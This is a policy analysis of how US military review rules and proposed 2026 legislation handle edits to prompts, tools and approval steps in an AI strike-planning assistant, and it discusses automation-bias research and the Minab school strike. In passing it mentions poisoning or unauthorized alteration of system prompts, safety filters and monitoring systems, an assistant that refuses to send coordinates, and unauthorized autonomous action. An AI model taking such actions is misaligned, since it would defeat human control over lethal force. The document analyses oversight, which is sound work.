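| Move | Version B | Version C | Version D | Version E |
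|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "nominated" | The assistant adds the target to a list | Same | Same | Same |
| From "nominated" to "selected" | The operator picks the target | The operator approves the batch | 30 seconds pass without an objection | Same as D |
| From "selected" to "coordinates sent" | The operator sends them | The operator sends them | The assistant sends them | The software allows it, but the assistant refuses or fails |

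A matrix that also records who or what causes each move would show the change from C to D, because the assistant can now reach "coordinates sent" without a person. This effectively answers the complaint that the directive's vocabulary was written for an older generation of machines. The model produces open-ended text, but the scaffold turns it into a small number of actions that engineers can list.

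The matrix cannot capture the text itself. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of only 100 tokens, too many to give each its own state. If someone edits the prompt so that the assistant treats any truck near a launcher as a target, all 64 entries in the matrix stay the same, although the assistant now nominates different things. The software permits the same moves in Version E as in Version D, so an engineer who compared only the two matrices would see no difference.

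Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that older automated weapons had tragic accidents, but that engineers could trace afterwards why a given input had produced a given output. Modern machine-learning systems are not reliably predictable outside the conditions of their training.

The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new testing after any change to the operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". That reading is somewhat stricter than the text, because Section 3 does not mention machine learning as a cause and lets the test director decide how the rule applies. However, the duty to test "any further changes" does not depend on the matrix, so a prompt edit is not exempt merely because the list of states stays the same. Under Section 3, a new state leads to tailored tests and a changed matrix may lead to a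 full retest. The weakness is that no test result automatically sends the weapon back to the three senior officials.

Horowitz concedes in the interview with Schneider that it is hard to work out how to test large language models for safety-critical uses. He also doubts that an autonomous weapon built on one would survive the Pentagon's review. This is a different defense of the directive, in which the rules would work by keeping language models out of autonomous weapons. It applies only to weapons that get a senior review, which Versions B and C never would.

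### Where the weapon system ends

In the same interview, Horowitz argues that a model that runs only in the cloud can hardly power an autonomous weapon, because such weapons generally operate without a data link. This fits a missile that searches for a ship after the enemy has jammed its radio. But Version D's model can run on a server far from the front and send coordinates over a working link to a munition that cannot choose targets. Together they can select and attack a target without a person, though neither could alone.

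The conclusion that Version D needs senior review therefore depends on treating the assistant and the munitions as a single weapon system. The directive relies on the department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". Tan expects that autonomy may come to be spread across a mesh of connected platforms, which would make rules that focus on the individual weapon harder to apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that links such platforms as a weapon system in its own right. If officials instead regard the assistant as office software that sends messages to a munition, the modification clause does not cover changes to it.

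## The view that review should cover software that recommends targets

The software behind drones and loitering munitions can now merge sensor feeds, assign targets and work out when to strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, two analysts at CSIS, would treat that software as a weapon system in its own right, even if it runs on a server. They argue that the Pentagon overlooks this autonomy because officials who read Directive 3000.09 tend to picture the drone or munition instead.

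They define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can choose and attack targets after activation with no more input from a person, whether it is "embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". This definition applies the current directive's test to more things. It would settle the argument about Version D of the strike-planning assistant, which sends coordinates to munitions unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. A program office could no longer describe that assistant as office software that also sends messages to a weapon.

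Much of Bondar and Mande's evidence comes from Ukraine, which fields about 400 types of drone and coordinates them with a battle-management system called Delta. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, so they regard the coordinating software as the real fighting system. They want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from it in combat.

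Bondar and Mande's definition excludes versions A to C, which cannot engage anything without a person. But Bondar and Mande also write, more broadly, that the directive would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". A list of suggested targets can lead to a kill. They do not explain which of the two tests officials should use.

### The House provision

Lawmakers in the House have proposed wording that clearly includes software that only makes recommendations. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as printed by a subcommittee in May 2026, would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update department policy, including Directive 3000.09. The update would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as AI systems whose purpose is to "support, recommend, or materially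 influence" decisions about using force. Examples in the section are operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation. Senators and individual members have their own bills.

The table compares the two proposals with the 2023 directive for the versions of the assistant that leave the strike to a person.

| Version | 2023 directive | CSIS definition | House provision |
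|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers questions about imagery | No senior review | Not an autonomous weapon | Covered if its users intend it to help develop targets |
| B: nominates targets | No senior review | Not an autonomous weapon | Covered, because it recommends targets |
| C: nominates targets in batches for one-click approval | Probably no senior review | Not an autonomous weapon, unless the assistant can also reach the munitions | Covered, and the new screen reduces human involvement |

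The Secretary would sort covered systems by factors such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and operational consequence, then set approval and testing requirements for each category. Not every covered system would need senior review. Version A might need only a test report, while Version C might go to senior officials. Under the directive's current modification clause, reviewers have no reason to examine the change from Version B to Version C, which alters only the approval screen. They would have a reason under this approach because human involvement is one of the sorting factors.

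The new policy would also have to include procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". In its own summary, the subcommittee calls this "rapid revalidation", but revalidating a system means checking it again, while fielding it means putting it into use. "Material" is also as open to interpretation as "substantially" in the current clause.

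### Where the category would end

The word "support" could cover almost any staff tool. Software that forecasts which air base will run short of bombs influences what commanders attack next, and so does a weather model. The drafters limit the provision to systems "intended" for decisions about force, which probably excludes the weather model. But this limit works poorly for general-purpose software, because an officer can ask an assistant intended only for writing memos to compare two targets.

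Reviewers could also get more cases than they can handle. If people built agents as fast as Pentagon staff built the 103,000 office agents, and one in a thousand helped to plan strikes, the three senior officials would face about 100 new reviews every five weeks, not counting any prompted by later edits. The House provision avoids this only if the Secretary sends most systems to lower-level reviewers. Those reviewers would have to work quickly, because the preceding section of the same bill sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release.

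Delay also has a military downside. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in a demonstration several years ago, a 20-person Army team using Maven Smart System matched targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI for target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he expected that restrictions would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

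Officers most readily object that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The legal scholar Tal Mimran similarly considers Gospel, an Israeli system that suggests targets, "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", because commanders may disregard its recommendations. However, he still counts it as a "means of warfare", as AFCEA reported. Officials could take the same position and review recommendation software without calling it a weapon.

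Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House provision would be a "big change" and explained why earlier decisions may matter more than the final one. In conventional planning, many specialists argue over what to attack and how, and they check one another's work. Planners now ask AI to choose targets and build the strike plan. They can hardly tell how it reached its answer, so the person who approves the plan may be the only check left.

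Even if people approve each target carefully, software that finds more targets can lead to more destruction. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Software can remove that limit without anyone breaking the law or approving a target carelessly. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and whether armies with less software would destroy less is an open question.

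### How people respond to machine advice

Critics of the "person still decides" argument usually cite automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Experiments have found both this bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Their two experiments had 2,015 Israeli participants, according to the abstract reprinted in the security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might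 die.

Participants were warier of software than of an intelligence officer, which is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But this wariness does not guarantee that someone will notice when the software is wrong. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between the two sources disappeared, which the researchers interpret as more thoughtful evaluation. A developer who adds an explanation panel to the approval screen may therefore raise the number of strikes that people approve, even if the same model nominates the same targets.

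In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a 2022 survey.

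In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex and other differences, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time, or about one time in twelve, and the public 18.2 percent.

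The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but that number is less reliable. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds that should have included AI advice, about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions). The "rejections" therefore seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

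Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they had read that the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when they had read that it was still being tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But if someone edits a prompt after the tests, operators may trust the new configuration as much as the one that was tested.

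The cadet study repeated a much larger experiment on the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their identification 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background in it, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds. Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people rely on it more.

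People did far worse when they could not check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to take part in simulated drone strikes. Each participant briefly saw eight images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than chance.

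The participants in that study were not trained operators, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military procedures. The robot's humanlike manner may also have increased its influence. Even so, the gap between 58 percent and the cadets' 8 percent is large. One plausible reason is that the cadets could look at the plane again, while people in the drone simulation had to rely on a fading memory.

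The aircraft and drone experiments were also easier than Versions B and C in one respect, because participants made their own judgment before they received advice, whereas the operator of the strike-planning assistant starts with its list. None of these experiments lasted for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. A crew that has seen 500 good nominations may struggle to notice what a new model version gets wrong.

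### What makes an approval step real

The time available for each decision is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because how much is enough depends on what the operator has to check. Seven seconds may be enough to compare the shape of a wing with a chart, but the 15 seconds that Version C's operator has for each target are not enough to find out whether people still live in a building.

The best-known report of rapid target approval is disputed. According to CIGI's *AI at War*, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Israeli officers often took under 20 seconds to approve people whom a system named Lavender had marked as suspected militants, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent. Kahn and colleagues consider the accounts of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If they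 are right, the important setting was a threshold that someone could change, and measuring how long officers took to approve targets would not have revealed it.

A rejection rate is useful only alongside an error rate. Suppose 10 percent of the assistant's nominations are wrong and operators reject 2 percent of all nominations. Even if every rejection is correct, operators are missing four of every five errors. If only 2 percent of nominations are wrong, the same rejection rate could mean that operators catch every error. Testers can tell the difference by planting known bad targets in an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. They could repeat the exercise after changing the approval screen from Version B's to Version C's.

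Independent information probably matters most for checking a recommended target. An operator who sees only the assistant's summary can judge whether it is coherent but not whether it is true, and a second person with the same summary adds little. The operator needs information that the assistant did not select, such as a new image or the assessment of an analyst who works from different records.

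### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Press counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175, most of them children.

In March, US officials told The Intercept (2026) that a military investigation had made a preliminary finding of a "targeting error". The military had used long-outdated coordinates and mistaken the school for part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Investigators were asking whether AI had contributed, but officials told the New York Times that it was "human error" whether or not AI was involved, as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason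 to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

Later reports placed more of the blame on the targeting process. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times described a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share data. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform itself contained alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarized their account. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. A partisan newsletter relayed this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan,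 2026), which exaggerates the finding because AI was one cause among several.

The companies do not accept that their products were at fault. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in September. According to Air Force Times, Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven at the time, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. That would make it similar to Version B. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web.

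The Pentagon has published no findings that would settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded on July 13 that it release its findings, according to the Reuters report *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Newsweek reported that the department had still not released them by November 26.

If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a warning from the software, which is nearly the opposite of trusting it too much. Bloomberg's account could also be true, because hurried staff might rely on a platform for its speed and still dismiss its alerts. The old coordinates could have led to the same strike without any AI. But in every account a person approved the target, apparently without a current, independent look at the site.

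A review of the missile alone would not have uncovered the problem, because the missile hit the place that planners had chosen. Reviewers of the targeting software could have asked whether a user could dismiss an alert about old intelligence and still send the target forward. Developers can change that permission without altering the model or the munition. The public reports do not explain how the alerts worked or who could override them.

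## The view that Congress should write the review into law

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Its Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in urgent cases. In June 2026 several senators, nearly all of them Democrats, proposed writing the review into law so that a later defense secretary could not weaken it without Congress.

Their worry has a precedent in 2023, when the department, without needing Congress's approval, dropped its rule on what semi-autonomous weapons may do after losing contact with their operators.

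Defense Secretary Hegseth gave supporters of a statute another reason in January, when he ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. If vendors may not set their own limits, the law is the main outside limit left, and no law currently requires the senior review.

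In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted both chambers' defense bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wanted limits on military use of AI in that year's defense act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### What is already law

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. The Secretary must also tell Congress about changes to the directive. LawAI, a research organization that studies law and AI, says the 2026 act also orders a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department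 uses.

None of these duties requires the department to conduct the review. If the department abolished it, the Secretary would have to notify Congress but would not have to restore it. A yearly list of approved weapons also would not show whether a unit rewrote a weapon's prompt after it was approved.

### What the bills would do after an edit

Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defense spending and armed services, introduced the most influential proposal, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707 in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*). Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) is the strictest. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), known as the HALO Act, is closest to the current directive.

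All three would require approval before the military fields most new autonomous weapons. They differ on what happens when an authorized person changes an approved weapon's prompt, tools or permissions. The table applies them to the invented strike-planning assistant. The first and third rows assume that officials (or Congress, under Gillibrand's bill) have already approved Version D, with its 30-second countdown.

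| Authorized change | Coons-Reed | Gillibrand | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version D's prompt now covers fuel trucks as well as launchers | Testing; a new review only if the result is no longer "substantially similar" | New authorization if fuel trucks fall outside what Congress approved | New review if the target set "materially" differs |
| A new tool and countdown turn Version C into Version D | Review, unless an exception applies | Illegal, unless an exception applies or Congress approves the weapon | Review, unless an exemption applies |
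| Version D's countdown drops from 30 seconds to 5 | Testing; probably no new review until the approval expires | No new authorization, unless the countdown was one of the approved limits | Testing; a new review only if the countdown counts as part of the "algorithms" |

An edit that makes a weapon autonomous would generally need approval under any of the bills, as it does now under the directive, but an edit to a weapon that is already autonomous would often need only tests.

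### An approval that expires

Coons and Reed would make each approval valid for three years. Approvals under the directive have no expiry date, and adding one would catch slow drift that no single edit reveals. But if the vendor supplied a new model every three months, a weapon could run on a dozen models before anyone had to review it again.

Under Coons and Reed's bill, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would also count as approved between reviews. The bill doesn't list any characteristics to compare, whereas the directive lists five, including targets and missions. The bill implies but does not state that other variants need their own review. Its testing rules repeat the directive's almost word for word, including those on operating states and the state transition matrix. As under the directive, no test result would automatically send a weapon back to senior officials.

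The bill would also change who conducts the review. At present, three officials must agree at each stage. Coons and Reed would leave both decisions to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. A single reviewer is a weaker check than three officials with different jobs, but one signature is quicker to get, which matters if software changes are to trigger new reviews more often. The first review would also come earlier, before prototyping.

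Some of the bill's exceptions are wider than the directive's. Coons and Reed would exempt supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, even if the weapons do not defend a base or a crewed platform. A program office could argue that Version D, which an operator supervises and which strikes launchers about to fire, intercepts "time-critical" attacks and needs no review. Exempt weapons would also not be subject to the bill's testing rules, although the directive would still require tests as long as the Pentagon kept it.

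The bill is unclear about whether it covers software that only recommends targets. The review applies to autonomous weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability", a phrase the sponsors do not define. Taken literally, it would mean that even office agents that summarize memos have to go to an under secretary for review. But one exception removes "systems that are not weapon systems", which would exclude the memo agents and probably versions A to C.

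### What a weapon can do, and what its users intend

Schiff's modification clause uses the directive's five characteristics but replaces "substantially differ" with "materially differ". It also omits the phrase that limits new reviews to changes outside "the scope of what was previously approved". That makes it harder for a program office to rely on a vaguely worded approval.

Schiff's less obvious change, to the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, may matter more. The directive's exemption depends on what the weapon's users intend. Schiff would exempt such a weapon only if it has no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". If a developer left the tasking tool installed in Version C, the program office could still claim the directive's exemption, but not Schiff's. Schiff's test is better for software whose abilities depend on which tools are connected, because an engineer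 can check a list of tools and permissions more easily than anyone can check an intention.

Schiff would also restore the rule on lost communications that the department dropped in 2023. He would allow but not require testers to check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment, which is the concern with the shortened countdown.

### Gillibrand's list of forbidden alterations

Gillibrand's bill is the only one of the three that mentions system prompts. It defines a "covered incident" to include the poisoning, corruption, manipulation or "unauthorized alteration" of items including system prompts, safety filters, the document collections that a model searches, monitoring systems and the mechanisms that deliver model updates.

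A contractor that develops or provides a frontier model must report such an incident to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within 72 hours of discovering the alteration. The Secretary then has seven days to notify the armed services committees, so Congress might hear about it ten days after the discovery. The Secretary must also report incidents that the department discovers itself. This part of the bill does not suspend the weapon's approval or require a new one.

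The list also leaves out ordinary edits. A sergeant who has permission to edit the prompt but does it badly has not made an unauthorized alteration. If the model then took "unauthorized autonomous action", a different item on the list would apply, and the contractor would have seven days to report it. So the reporting duty is useful only if somebody has written down who may change what, because almost no edit is unauthorized where every user may edit the prompt.

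Other parts of the bill go further and would require a senior official to approve AI that supports lethal targeting, including target recommendation, before its operational use. That requirement would cover versions B and C, though the bill has no clause on when a changed version needs approval again. The official would also have to ensure fallback procedures exist in case the system degrades or behaves strangely. Those procedures would help a crew whose assistant had become version E and stopped sending coordinates.

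Gillibrand would ban autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, such as the defense of bases and crewed platforms. She leaves out the directive's exemption for weapons that defend drones, the one Version D's developers would most likely have claimed. Any other autonomous weapon would need a joint resolution of Congress that names the weapon and its mission. The authorization would lapse after three years, and to renew it the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

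### The committee's version and its fate

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784*. The Republican majority accepted the language, Liang reported, and the committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense. The committee also used large parts of Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he wrote to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) explained in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

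According to Liang, the committee would write the 2023 review process into law and set testing criteria. Operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe for taking manual control. The military would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The records could be particularly useful after a software change. If they include the prompt, the model version and the tool calls behind each nomination, investigators can find out which configuration produced a bad target. "Logic" is harder to apply to a language model, because the reasons it writes down may not be what produced its answer. The repository could show that several units had trouble after the same update, if those units report it. But the records and the repository would help people learn about a change only after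 it had taken effect. Because the committee largely followed Coons and Reed on the review itself, an authorized edit would probably lead to tests rather than a new approval.

Another section calls for an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. If this one had to list prompts, tools and permissions as well as models, reviewers could compare a changed system against it.

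The House bill is looser, leaving most of the details to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new draft, followed on December 8. It appears to be the compromise between the two chambers, because it repeats many headings from the Senate committee's bill and refers to a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators explain what they agreed. Its opening titles, on procurement and research, include autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels but no general review of autonomous weapons. The review's absence there is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped it, since the Senate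 committee had put it in a much later title with other AI measures. None of the 2027 provisions had become law when the draft appeared.

### Aging definitions and wartime delay

A directive is easier to correct than a statute, and the bills contain mistakes. Schiff's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", a missile that only identifies potential targets for its operator counts as autonomous. But the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so the same missile fits both definitions.

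Congress gets a chance to fix such errors every year in the defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee counts the 2027 bill as the 66th annual one. But a year is a long wait for a program office that needs to know which rule applies.

The sponsors treat later changes to Pentagon policy differently. Coons and Reed refer to several Pentagon instructions "or successor" documents, so those can change without a new law. Schiff ties weapons to the department's AI ethics principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. The Pentagon could add to those principles but could not lower the standard by rewriting them. Preventing that is the purpose of a statute, but any outdated principle would also stay in force until Congress acted.

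Delay in wartime is the more serious objection, at least to Gillibrand's bill. Lawmakers would have up to 30 days after the Secretary's request to introduce a joint resolution, and a committee could then hold it for another 20, so it might take 50 days just to reach the floor. Her certification rule is also broader than she may have intended. It appears to require 30 days' notice to Congress before the military fields even a semi-autonomous weapon, which she defines to include ordinary homing missiles.

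In extraordinary circumstances, Gillibrand would let the Secretary notify Congress up to 48 hours after first using a new category of high-consequence AI. The exception applies only to that notice, not to the senior official's approval or the 30-day certification.

Coons and Reed would let the Under Secretary waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a real conflict, with no upper limit. Their statute would be looser here than present policy, which is most naturally read as keeping the legal review in place when the senior review is waived. They would also exempt some weapons that nobody monitors continuously, if the Secretary finds them safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days. Courts might reject that committee veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn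 an executive decision.

Neither the Coons-Reed bill nor Gillibrand's sets a penalty for fielding a weapon without the required review. Congress would have to enforce the requirement through hearings and its control of the budget. Funding could also determine how long the tests take. The committee would give the main testing duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang reported.

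## The view that review should not delay fielding

The Trump administration regards slow approval as a danger to American troops. Its officials and supporters argue that rivals change their drones and software so fast that a US weapon can be outdated before it is approved. They also want the commanders who use a weapon to be responsible for it, rather than a review board in Washington.

Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January AI strategy memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. He wants operators to try AI in the field, give feedback within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

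Supporters of this view argue that delaying updates leads to deaths. Suppose enemy jamming starts to defeat a brigade's drones and engineers find a fix in three days, but approval takes six weeks. Until then, the brigade must fight with drones that miss or send soldiers to do the drones' work. Probably nobody will count the soldiers who die during the wait, although there would be an investigation if reviewers approved a bad update.

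Hegseth's memorandum and President Trump's June memorandum both prioritize speed and leave officials to identify which approvals cause delay, but neither proposes abolishing the senior review.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In the June 5 memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He did not say which barriers are unnecessary. The memorandum requires the updated Directive 3000.09 to be consistent with this policy, so the officials revising it must decide whether any part of the senior review is an unnecessary barrier.

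The same policy requires agencies to test their AI and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under the memorandum's definition, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and can "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not require a person to approve anything before a strike, so Version D of the strike-planning assistant, with its 30-second countdown, could meet it if it had a good activity log and an off switch.

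Trump also made commanders "responsible and accountable", but he did so in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Supporters read it as a general principle that the chain of command is responsible for AI. That reading is consistent with the memorandum's opening section, but the paragraph adds no duty to check weapon software.

Observers disagreed about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the administration treated speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, in the same piece, saw more continuity than change. He agreed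 that people should be accountable for military AI but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out such a policy.

### The bar on vendor changes

The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets limits on a model's use.

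This is a configuration control, because it treats the fielded system as a baseline that outsiders may not change without permission. Agencies must ensure that vendors cannot make such changes, but the memorandum lets them do this through contract clauses, which can forbid a change without making it impossible. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

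The rule does not cover the military's own edits, as the strike-planning assistant shows.

| Change to the assistant | Does the vendor rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model, and the assistant stops sending coordinates | Yes, if the change is "material" |
| A contractor adds the tasking tool at the program office's request | Yes, but the office's own consent may count as federal approval |
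| An enemy hacker rewrites the prompt | Yes |
| A unit rewrites the prompt to include fuel trucks | No |
| A government developer cuts the countdown from 30 seconds to 5 | No |

In stating the rule, the memorandum names only companies and adversaries. A public summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, refers to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", which taken literally would include a military unit.

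Supporters have a reason to treat a vendor's edits differently from a soldier's. A commander can order a soldier to undo an edit and punish one who made it without permission, but a company is outside the chain of command and may put its own policies first. This difference matters for assigning blame and correcting mistakes, but it does not change how the assistant behaves after an edit. If the assistant stops sending coordinates during a battle, the crew is in the same danger whether the cause was a vendor's update or a sergeant's prompt.

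The rule also does not specify which official approves a vendor's change or what that official must check. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, so the approval could become a formality.

### Who may change software inside the Pentagon

Hegseth's January memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to AI, along with contracting and hiring. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive "non-statutory requirements". When he announced the policy, Hegseth said that such barriers were now "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

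No law requires the senior review, so the board could claim the power to waive it. But Directive 3000.09 allows only the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review, and the January memorandum does not mention the directive. This uncertainty strengthens the case for a statute, since the board could not waive a review that Congress required.

*Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), issued in September, sets general rules for the Pentagon's software, from code embedded in equipment to tools that need no programming. It tells teams to treat testing and deployment "as continuous activities, not final gates", and managers to delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level". It also requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. For each AI capability, teams must set measurable performance standards, confirm before deployment that the system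 meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers remain "fully accountable" for code that AI writes.

Continuous testing could catch changes that would never reach the senior review. If engineers tested every update on the same set of known images, they might discover within hours that a new model was mistaking buses for launchers.

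The September rules are weaker on changes to the operator's role. A small team may regard a shorter countdown as a technical choice it is free to make. The requirement for human approval covers changes that AI writes, not a prompt that a sergeant types. Teams must record which models they used to write or test software, but it is unclear whether they must also record the model running inside a weapon. Directive 3000.09 still applies, but the rules do not list it as a reference, so a team that follows the rules is not reminded to check whether a change makes a weapon autonomous.

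The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring these decisions closer to the front. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" and to link operators with engineers and entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation. Decisions and money would move toward front-line units. According to a November 30 memo Vincent obtained, officials plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

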